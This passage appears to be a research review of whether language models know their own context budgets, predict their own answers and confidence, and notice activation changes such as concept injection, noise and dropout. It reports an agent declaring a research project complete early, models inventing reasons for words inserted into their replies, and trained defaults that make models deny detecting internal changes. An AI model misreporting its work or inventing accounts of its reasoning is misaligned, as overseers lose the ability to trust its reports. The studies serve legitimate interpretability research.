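Telling the model the enforced limit seems to help compared with saying nothing. But telling it that the task was one item in a batch of automated evaluations helped more, by 2.8 points (95% interval −0.7 to +6.2). A countdown of the remaining tokens after every turn did no better than a neutral message (58.0% versus 58.7%).

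The model also showed no sign of context anxiety when the limit was stated but not enforced. The prompt gave it a budget of 1,532 tokens, but it used 9,281 on average, so it apparently ignored the figure. The tasks were short and needed little planning, and Nabi and colleagues tested no frontier models.

A running token count helps when a model has to write a text of a given length. After each sentence, Xiao and colleagues inserted the number of tokens used so far, and the average error in the length of Qwen3-8B's summaries fell from 52 tokens to 23.

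### Compacting early despite a usage display

Stronger models respond more to budget information, but they may still act much too soon. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA gave four models a live display of their context use and a tool for compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary to free space. The models answered questions about US government finances from a large document collection and entered machine learning competitions. The researchers instructed the models to consider compacting only when the context was 85% full, then removed that instruction and recorded how full the context was when each model first compacted.

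| Model | Context budget | First compaction with the instruction | First compaction without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 tokens | 84% full | 29% full |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 tokens | 83% full | 40% full |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 tokens | almost never compacted | 16% full |

These figures are medians. At 16%, Opus had used about 20,000 tokens and had more than 107,000 left. The instruction had less effect on the fourth model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

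The display showed the models how much space they had, so they didn't need to guess. Devoto and colleagues suspect that training taught the models to keep their contexts short. Kimi K3's training, for example, penalised runs that exceeded a token budget. This explanation is untested, but the effect of a single instruction suggests that the models were following a habit more than judging what the task needed.

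Compacting early can help by reducing context rot. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, Kimi K3 processed 41% fewer input tokens when it managed its own context than when the harness did, and scored slightly higher (43% versus 41%). But with budgets of 128,000 or more and no instruction about when to compact, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction. The benchmarks have only 90 questions and 22 competitions, so chance may account for some of that difference. GPT and Opus had no comparable drop in accuracy.

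Opus also did something closer to what Cognition saw. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, it usually gave its final answer when warned that the context was nearly full, although it could have compacted the context and continued. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.5, since the limit really was close here.

### Budgets left unspent

Agents can also misjudge budgets of money and time, even when they can look up the figures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 two research projects, each with six days and $3,000 for model use. The agents could check their spending at any time and, according to the logs, often did. Although the instructions encouraged them to use what was left, one agent spent just over a third of its money and the other about 40%.

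Neither agent had reached its goal of a paper good enough for a leading conference. Automated reviews the agents requested kept finding serious faults, and human experts rejected both papers. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another negative review. One agent had also planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

The unspent money doesn't prove that an agent misjudged the budget, because it may have run out of good ideas. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents underestimated how much they could do in a few hours because they learned from text about people, who work more slowly. The researchers also cite PostTrainBench, a test of training small models, where people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

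The opposite happened when the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Three runs are too few to show which error is more common.

### Remaining length in a model's activations

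Models may have better information about the remaining work than their estimates and decisions suggest. Merzouk and colleagues found that a probe can predict how many tokens are left in an answer, even before the model has written anything. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, the probe's predictions of answer length at that point were off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median. A prediction based only on the question's length and wording achieved about half of that improvement.

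The probe's estimate can also rise during an answer. Models often write "Wait" when they retract something they have just written. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", the estimate rose by 73 tokens on average, while it fell by 0.7 at comparable points elsewhere. The jump may reflect a signal inside the model that more work was coming, but the probe could also have just learned to raise its estimate at that word.

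To test whether this information can affect the answer, the researchers shifted Llama's activations along the direction the probe uses. The shifts changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses this information to set the length when nobody interferes.

It also doesn't show that the model could report the information. A direct test would be to shift the same activations and ask the model how much it still has to write. If its estimate rose and fell with the shift, the report would depend on the model's internal state, as Lindsey's definition of introspection requires.

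## Whether a model predicts its own answers better than outsiders do

A model that correctly predicts that its answer will be long may have used a signal from its own activations. But it may also have learned from its training text that such questions usually get long answers, in which case anyone who had read enough similar answers could have made the same prediction. To separate these explanations, researchers have model A and model B both predict how A would respond to a prompt, after training B on thousands of A's responses. If A is more accurate, it may have used information about itself that those responses don't contain, which would be privileged access. A's success is no evidence of privileged access if B does just as well.

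### Predicting the second letter of an answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own responses. In one question, the model had to suppose it was completing the sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and name the second character of its response. If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They asked about a property because a model could predict the response itself by ignoring the word "suppose" and completing the sentence. Other questions were whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more profitable of two options. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

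Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new sets of prompts. The outsiders trained on the same number of examples about the model they had to predict.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
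| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own answers better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. GPT-3.5 predicted its own answers only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than an outside model did.

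The trained models could also predict how likely their answers were. Suppose that a model, when asked for an animal, writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked to predict the second character of its answer, it should give "a" a 70% chance. On a task like this, training on its own behaviour cut Llama's average error in these probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, while the outsider's error was 21.3. Each training example contained only the most likely answer, so the models could not have copied the probabilities from them.

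In another experiment, after GPT-4o had learned to predict its own answers, the researchers changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. It had not been trained to predict its new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts a property of its response by working out the response internally before writing anything, which they call self-simulation. This would explain why the models failed when the response was long. When predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, or the length of their response, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. An agent therefore can't rely on this ability to estimate how many tokens a report will take.

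The advantage also disappeared for some short questions. Models often change a right answer when the user asks "Are you sure?", and Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would do so, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. The training improved their predictions considerably, but each model predicted its own answers no better than the other model did after the same training. A model can therefore learn to predict its own behaviour usefully without privileged access to its own workings.

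### Comparing a model with its near-twins

A model could predict its own answers better than other models do simply because it is more similar to itself than they are. If Llama answers a question about itself by picking whatever seems most plausible given its training, its guess will tend to fit its own behaviour better than GPT-4o's guess would. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this by comparing 21 open models, some of them nearly identical, including models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

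They gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The other measure comes from asking the model which sentence is better English and comparing the probabilities of its possible replies. If a model can introspect, its replies should match its own direct preferences better than they match a near-twin's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its replies correlate at 0.20 with its own preferences, 0.20 with the near-twin's and 0.12 with an unrelated model's. The replies match the model's own preferences better than the unrelated model's, but similarity explains the whole difference, because they match the near-twin's equally well.

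On 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough for a difference to show, no model's replies correlated with its own preferences at more than 0.25. Once the researchers controlled for similarity between models, a model's replies matched its own preferences no better than they matched other models' preferences. The same was true when the models chose the next word in a text, even in nonsense sentences, which had no correct answer that could lead all the models to the same choice.

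Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict their own answers. Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly without such training, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The similarity objection applies to the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, but not directly to the experiment that changed GPT-4o's behaviour, which compared the model only with its earlier version. Because that experiment included no outside model, it doesn't show that one would have done worse. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger commercial models might pass their test.

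### Labels that the input gives away

An outsider can be a simple classifier instead of a language model. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) gave such classifiers only the input, as the vectors for each token before the model processes them. If a classifier can predict a supposedly internal state from the input alone, a model could also do so without access to that state.

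Singh and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment in which researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations. The model saw some sentences with their group labels and had to label new ones. The earlier researchers took its success as a sign that it could monitor its activations, but the classifiers did as well as the model or better. In another version, the groups largely followed whether a sentence described something unethical, such as telling a crying baby "I hate you". When Singh and colleagues based the groups on an arbitrary pattern of activations instead, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the larger group. This control is less conclusive, because a model might have access to some of its states and still be unable to pick out an arbitrary pattern from a few examples.

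They also re-examined a test of conflicting information. For example, a model might know that the capital of France is Paris but receive a text claiming that it is Rome. The model had to predict which of three levels described how strongly its activations favoured each answer. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A classifier that received only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 55%. The classifier could learn from up to 450 examples, while the model had 30, but its scores still show that the names alone provide much of the information needed to predict the level.

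Singh and colleagues accept that Binder's self-simulation would count as privileged access, but not as introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires the model to represent its own state as a state. They point out that every language model uses its activations to judge whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection.

A 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues has been described as the most carefully controlled positive result. GPT-4o learned to choose between options of the same kind, such as two flats or two fridges, using random weights for five features. It then reported the weights in a separate conversation. Its reports correlated with the weights behind its choices at 0.54, or 0.74 after training on accurate reports. Nobody could have guessed the random weights from common sense, but an outsider who saw enough of the choices could work them out, which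 is how the researchers measured them.

### Is confidence about the model or about the question?

The technician mostly wants to know whether the model will read the serial number correctly, rather than which character it will write. To separate a model's knowledge of its own abilities from a general sense of which questions are hard, Moran and Whiting asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks before the models tried them. When two models gave different predictions for a question, Moran and Whiting checked whether the one that answered "yes" did better than the one that answered "no".

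On a scale from −1 to 1, the average agreement was only 0.037 for general-knowledge questions from the SQuAD benchmark. This small effect disappeared in comparisons between models with similar overall accuracy. A Claude model's estimates of its own chances of answering correctly fitted a Gemini model's results about as well as they fitted Claude's.

The consensus of all the models was also a better guide than a model's own verdict. For one or two models per benchmark, the researchers asked the same question 20 times and used the share of "yes" answers as the model's confidence. For GPT-4o on mathematics, this confidence measure had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.74 for the consensus. The consensus did better in six of the seven comparisons and about equally well in the other.

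In mathematics, unlike elsewhere, differences in confidence did predict which model would do better, even between models of similar accuracy. However, reasoning models were often solving the problem when asked whether they could solve it. This would give the technician a reliable answer, but it isn't evidence that a model knows whether it can solve a problem before trying.

Each model gave only a "yes" or "no" in the main comparison, which hides small differences in confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) used finer measures and found more evidence of self-knowledge. It compared attempts at questions that the same number of other models had solved, which should reduce the effect of difficulty the models share. Stated confidence still separated right from wrong attempts with an AUROC of 0.74, averaged over nine benchmarks and four models. A record of a model's own past results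 improved the estimates, while another model's record didn't provide the same information. But the difficulty score came from only three other models, so questions with the same score could still differ a lot in difficulty.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found a much weaker signal. Models were generally more confident about famous subjects than obscure ones. Among obscure subjects, they were slightly more confident about facts they knew. The correlation was 0.134, which, when squared, accounts for about 1.8% of the variation in confidence.

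### Predicting success without an outsider

Barkan, Black and Sourbut's study of coding tasks shows why a model's self-knowledge can be useful even if nobody has shown that the model predicts its own answers better than outsiders do. The researchers asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it, with reasoning switched off so that the models couldn't solve the tasks first. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve.

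The researchers then offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a solved task and costing $1 for a failed one. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept only about half the contracts, which raised its profits. It had become more cautious, but no better at picking the tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profits stayed near zero.

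Starting a task didn't reliably improve the models' predictions either. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence also rose on tasks they eventually failed. Barkan and colleagues did not have anyone else predict the models' success, so a general sense of which tasks are hard could explain why the models' predictions were better than chance.

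### Games that need no self-report

A model may have a useful internal signal of its confidence but express it badly in words. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore tested whether models act on their confidence. In his Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate has performed, then either answers each question itself or passes it to that teammate. The goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. If the model can judge its own knowledge, it should keep the questions it can answer and pass the others to the teammate.

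Ackerman compared these decisions with whether the models had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test. He controlled for features that make a question look hard, such as its topic and length. Across 17 models and four question sets, the partial correlation between having been right in the earlier test and choosing to answer was at most 0.3. Many models had a significant result on at least one set, but few did on all four.

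Being right is a rough measure of confidence, since a model can be sure and wrong. For models that make their token probabilities available, Ackerman also used the entropy of the answer, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly across the options. With four options, it is 0.24 bits for probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, and 2 bits for 25% each. The partial correlation between entropy and the decision to answer or delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate who had got everything right, so the models may have used their confidence less than they could have.

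In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question again and is told that its earlier answer, which it can't see, was wrong. To avoid repeating that answer, it has to work out what it would have said. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the earlier response had been "lost in transmission". The score is

score = (changes when told it was wrong − changes when told it was lost) / (100% − changes when told it was lost)

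A model that changes 50% of its answers in the first case and 20% in the second would score 30 / 80, or 37.5%. The actual effects were modest, and the alternative explanations Ackerman tested could account for the results of every model except the GPT models.

The Delegate Game is stronger evidence that models can use some signal of confidence than that outsiders lack access to that signal. Topic and length are a weak stand-in for what an outsider could know. Ackerman did not control for how many other models got each question right, so part of the correlation may reflect some questions being hard for models in general. Still, the signal seems to have some connection with self-reports. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* trained Llama-3.1-8B on the Delegate Game with only "answer" or "delegate" as labels, and the model's stated confidence then matched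 the uncertainty in its answers more closely.

*Me, Myself, and π* does include outsiders, and its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. A model has to predict a particular word of its response, predict what it will decide after reasoning about an ethical dilemma, recognise which wording of a question led to its response, and write clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a word. Without special training, models generally did better on themselves than other models did on them (p = 0.021). However, unlike Binder's outsiders, the other models had not been trained on the target's behaviour, and the comparison doesn't control for similarity between models. Nearly all the models also scored above 90% on the clue task, which left little room for differences.

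In the dilemma task, GPT-5.2 predicted what it would decide after reasoning. This prediction was closer to its eventual decision than its immediate answer was. The researchers interpret this as the model having access to its longer-term behaviour. But the prompt for the prediction mentioned careful reasoning, which may have just made the model give less extreme probabilities. For example, if its immediate answer was 95% and its answer after reasoning was 70%, any prompt that made it more hesitant would have brought its prediction closer to 70%.

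### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of outsider.

| Study | Outsider | Did the model do better than the outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Another model, trained on the target's behaviour | Yes for properties of short answers, no for giving in to "Are you sure?" |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Another small model with the same training | No |
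| Song and colleagues | Other models, including near-twins | Not after controlling for similarity |
| Singh and colleagues | Classifier that received only the input | No |
| Moran and Whiting | Consensus of 20 models | Almost never |
| *Me, Myself, and π* | Other models without training on the target | Yes, on average |
| Ackerman | None, but controls for how hard a question looks | Not tested, weak signal remained |
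| Barkan and colleagues | None | Not tested |

Whether a model has an advantage over outsiders also depends on the kind of question. Binder's positive results concern what a model would write, which it might work out in advance if the answer is short. Whether that answer is correct also depends on facts outside the model, and even perfect self-simulation would reveal only what the model would say and how probable that answer was. For broad descriptions of behaviour, *Strangers to Themselves* found that models' accounts of themselves fitted other models about as well as they fitted the models that gave them.

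Part of the dispute is over what "introspection" means. Binder and colleagues define it as reporting what an outsider couldn't, even a more capable outsider with the model's training data. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* sets a stricter standard, under which no outside method that uses the same amount of computation or less may be as reliable. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that a model's guesses about its own sampling temperature don't meet this standard. Singh and colleagues would require evidence about the mechanism even if the model outperformed outsiders in every such comparison. These differences affect what to call the ability, but a user who only needs a correct warning can ignore them.

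### What carries over to images and missing input

None of these experiments tested whether models can report missing or unreadable input. Noticing an absent photo or a manual that stops mid-sentence doesn't require privileged access, since an outsider with the same input could notice both. The negative results on privileged access are therefore no reason to expect models to miss such problems.

The results on confidence are more relevant to whether the model can read a blurred serial number. The Delegate Game resembles the choice between reading the number and passing it to a person, and its results suggest that a model could make that choice somewhat better than chance. Moran and Whiting's results suggest that asking several models whether they could read the number might work better than asking one. This fits Kim and Moon's visual tests, where other models' results were a better guide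 than a model's own predictions.

A model's prediction of its own answer is less useful here. The model might be able to predict the last digit it would give, but the technician can just ask it to read the number, and correctly predicting a wrong digit wouldn't help.

A fair test with photos would also need to give the outsider the same picture. If the server shrinks the photo only for the first model, the outsider might predict that model's errors better just because it can read the plate. Even with identical pixels, the models' image encoders may keep different details, so a model could have information about its own view of the plate that the outsider lacks. Researchers would still have to rule out the similarity effect that Song and colleagues found before attributing better self-prediction to introspection.

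## Whether a model notices changes made inside it

A model's reports about its internal state are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. If a model reports doubt about a serial number, it may be describing its own state or just writing what a cautious assistant would write. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a model's activations and then asking whether it notices anything. Since they know what they changed, they can mark the answer right or wrong.

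### Concept injection

Lindsey used a method called concept injection on nine Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1. The first step is to find the pattern of activity that represents a concept. A model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which updates the activations for every token. To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average for the same request about other words:

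concept vector = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

The subtraction removes whatever all such requests have in common. The second step is to add the pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

In this conversation, the model was told that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so in half the trials. It was then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. The text was the same with and without an injection, so the model couldn't get the answer from it.

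A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the right concept, and reported an injection before writing the concept's name. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

Injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. The model usually denied noticing anything when the injection was too weak, and the concept dominated its answer when the injection was too strong. For example, a model injected with "dust" described a faint speck of dust as though it could see one. With injections in later layers, Opus sometimes denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported that something was odd.

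The explanation in the prompt also helped. Without it, when Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model answered "yes" 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested the model had recognised the concept. This question is closer to ordinary use, where nobody warns a model that its activations may have changed.

### Four criteria for introspection

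Lindsey defines introspection by four criteria, and the experiment's design follows from them. The first, accuracy, is easy to check because the researcher chose the concept. Injection tests the second, grounding, directly because it changes the model's internal state but not the text. To meet the third, internality, the model had to report the injection before it wrote the word.

The evidence for the fourth, that the model registers the state as its own (metacognitive representation), is indirect. A "bread" pattern pushes a model towards writing "bread", but there is no obvious reason why it would push the model towards "yes", and injections did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Some further step must therefore turn the pattern into a report, though Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not identify it.

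### Telling an injected concept from something read or seen

The technician needs to know whether the model read a digit from the photo or supplied it itself. Lindsey tested something similar with text, showing a model a sentence while injecting an unrelated concept into the sentence's activations. In one version, the model had to say what word it was thinking about. In another, it had to repeat the sentence exactly. All the models did both tasks well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, so the injected concept had not overwritten the text. Lindsey takes this as proof that the ability exists, but not that it is general, because removing "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models much worse.

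The experiment didn't test whether the model could tell where the word had come from, though. A model could answer "bread" without registering that bread wasn't in the sentence. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six vision-language models. On each trial, the model had to name the main object in an image, report whether the researchers had injected a thought, and name that thought. The prompt stated that an injected thought was separate from the image.

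Only Gemma-3-27B reliably identified injected concepts. The table shows its answers when the image was plain grey and the researchers added a concept at different places.

| Where they added the concept | Reported as visible | Reported an injection | Correctly named as injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the answer | 23% | 45% | 35% |
| Image tokens, layer 21 | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Image tokens, layer 5 | 62% | 0% | 0% |
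| Image encoder | 43% | 0% | 0% |

The rows also differ in the strength and type of pattern, so the injection's location may not explain the whole difference. But Gemma never reported an injection when the concept entered along the route that image information takes. Instead, it described pizzas in a photo of a zebra. Random patterns in the image tokens, at four times the strength used for concepts in layer 21, led it to report an injection in up to 46% of trials. So Gemma could report a meaningless disturbance in the image tokens, but it mistook an injected concept for an object in the photo.

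Even for concepts added to the answer tokens, the share correctly named as injected fell from 35% to 3% when the image contained an unrelated object. Asking about the injection before asking about the image reduced it to zero. When nothing had been injected, InternVL3.5-8B still reported an injected thought for almost every picture of an object, offering words such as "ripe" for an apple.

The researchers then asked Gemma for ordinary captions of 108 photos, without mentioning thoughts. After an injection into the image tokens, 87% of the captions mentioned an object that wasn't there. When the researchers asked directly whether the object was in the image, "yes" answers rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and unrelated injections had a similar effect on the answers. So a model asked directly about a suspicious detail may give an answer that differs from its caption.

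If a model's guess at a blurred digit entered its processing in the same way, the model would report having read the digit. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues think ordinary hallucinations could arise this way, but they haven't shown that this happens without an injection.

### Words placed in a model's mouth

Developers can write the beginning of a model's reply, or all of it, and have the model continue from there. Lindsey used this to test whether a model can tell its own output from words that someone else inserted. He asked the model to read a sentence and name the word that came to mind, then replaced its answer with a random word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, models typically replied that it was an accident.

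A model could conclude that the inserted reply "bread" wasn't its own by rereading the conversation and noticing that the word doesn't fit. To find out whether the model also used its earlier activations, Lindsey injected the activation pattern for "bread" while it processed the sentence before the inserted reply. Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as its own more often and made up a reason for having chosen it. Injecting a different concept did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the reply.

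So the model's answer depended partly on what its activations had represented before the word appeared. This check is useful in ordinary conversations, where users can also insert words into a model's reply. But the same result shows that the check can be fooled, and that a model can invent an explanation of why it wrote something even when its claim to have meant it has some internal basis. The effect was strongest at a layer just past the middle of the model, earlier than in the other experiments, so Lindsey suspects that several separate mechanisms are involved.

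Bai and colleagues found that models are poor at recognising their own writing in a new conversation. This may be partly because the new conversation lacks the original prompt and the activations that preceded the text.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it was

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%. In a few dozen trials without an injection, neither model reported one. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time and Llama at most 13%.

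The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. If the models had partly recognised the concepts, one would expect related mistakes, such as "cake" for "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, a model names the right concept only because the continuing injection pushes it towards writing that word. Two further results support this. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in the later layers. Correct names also appeared later in the answers than wrong ones. For one of the layers, they appeared after about 43 words, compared with 12 for wrong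 names.

Gemma's results fit this explanation less well. Under the same injection and by the same strict measure, it named the concept 31% of the time when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked about injected thoughts, but only 3% of the time when they asked for the first word that came to mind. If the injection simply made Gemma more likely to say the word, the question should have mattered less. None of the other models that followed the "first word" prompt showed this difference.

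Even detection is doubtful at some settings. In many layers, an injection made Qwen about as likely to report that another model had received a thought as to report that it had received one itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. With a strong injection at layer 30, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of answers, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still believe Qwen detects something, because at that layer it reported injected thoughts in itself more often than it made any of these other claims.

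However, they have withdrawn a stronger claim, that Qwen has direct access to its own state. Their evidence was that Qwen reported injections in some early layers much more often in itself than in the other model. But the question about the other model had a longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself with a similarly long prompt, it reported injections just as rarely.

### Why a model may answer "no"

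In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, traced how Gemma-3-27B answers when asked whether it notices a change made inside it. Some internal components, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "no" by default. Other components in earlier layers respond to unusual activity and suppress the gates, which makes a "yes" possible. The model uses mostly different components, in later layers, to name the inserted concept.

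The default develops during training. Before its final training stages, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. Another model, OLMo, learned to tell the two cases apart when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when they only trained it to imitate good answers.

Training also seems to make models too reluctant to report what they detect. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 11% to 64% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7%. They then trained a single vector to add to the model's activations, which raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. So if a model says it notices nothing unusual, that is only weak evidence that there is no sign of a change inside it.

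*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division with a different method. The prompt listed ten words, and the researchers either injected a concept at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to give the position of the injection or answer "none". The researchers read the answer from the model's scores for the possible replies, so they didn't need another model to judge it.

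| Model | Found the right position | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |

Random guessing would pick the right position 10% of the time. These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the positions, and they come from concepts that had worked well in earlier trials. The labels had a large effect. When they were shuffled digits, Llama wrongly named a position in 87% of trials without an injection.

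Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. In their analysis, 32 heads affect whether the model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer affect which position it names. When the researchers reset the 32 heads to their normal values, the model mostly answered "none", even though the later heads still carried information about the position.

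### Information that never reaches the answer

In contrast, Ferrara (2026) found no evidence that models can report such changes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* describes altering the activations of eight open models as they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asking the models whether their computation had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, the models' answers separated real changes from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

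However, a simple probe detected the changes from the activations with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. Ferrara also trained a model to report such changes, and it classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly. Rivera and Africa had similarly found in *Steering Awareness* (2025) that training can make much smaller models detect injections reliably. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it tended to be less confident in that answer when Ferrara had changed something (AUROC 0.647).

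Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters, far fewer than Lederman and Mahowald's. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Zou and colleagues' models were equally small. However, Zou and colleagues had chosen the layer, strength and concepts that worked best, and they asked for a position instead of a yes or no. In a yes-or-no test like Ferrara's, a strong default answer could hide a weak signal.

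*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected patterns associated with pain into models. The patterns changed the models' behaviour, and a probe could still detect them where the answer formed. The models reported them no more often than in matched control runs, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points.

Finding a change can also be an easy task. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and asked which one it was. They repeated the test on versions saved at different points in training. The probe's accuracy and the model's own show how early the information becomes available:

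| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe was right 37% of the time even before training, when the model's parameters were still random. A disturbance leaves a trace in later activations simply because of how the network passes information along. A model that learns to use this trace can find the disturbed sentence without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

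A failure is just as hard to interpret. The released model's accuracy was 89.6% when Rubin and colleagues made the change at layer 0, but 37.7% when they made it at layer 6. A researcher who tested only layer 6 would have greatly underestimated the model.

### Noise and dropout

Injected concepts have a meaning, which makes it hard to separate noticing them from being pushed to talk about them. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, avoided this problem by using meaningless disturbances. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each activation. Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero and multiplies the rest by

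1 / (1 − dropout rate)

so that the average stays the same. With a dropout rate of 0.5, about half the activations become zero and the others double. Some developers use dropout during training to make models more robust.

The researchers disturbed one of two sentences inside eight open models and asked the models which one. With a strong enough disturbance, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. The researchers then showed the models a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings tested, most answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 96% for noise. The disturbances did not make the models answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

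At these settings, the models still got at least 95% of simple comprehension questions right, such as which of two sentences was about animals. Most of the models could therefore report a disturbance before it stopped them from doing an easy task, though harder tasks might suffer earlier.

Two Qwen models could partly tell the disturbances apart without examples. When the choices were "masking" and "jitter", Qwen3-32B identified the strongest noise 87% of the time. With the labels "dropout" and "noise", it was right only 15% of the time because it was strongly biased toward answering "dropout". It still chose "noise" more often as the noise got stronger, and none of 50 unrelated pairs of labels produced the same pattern.

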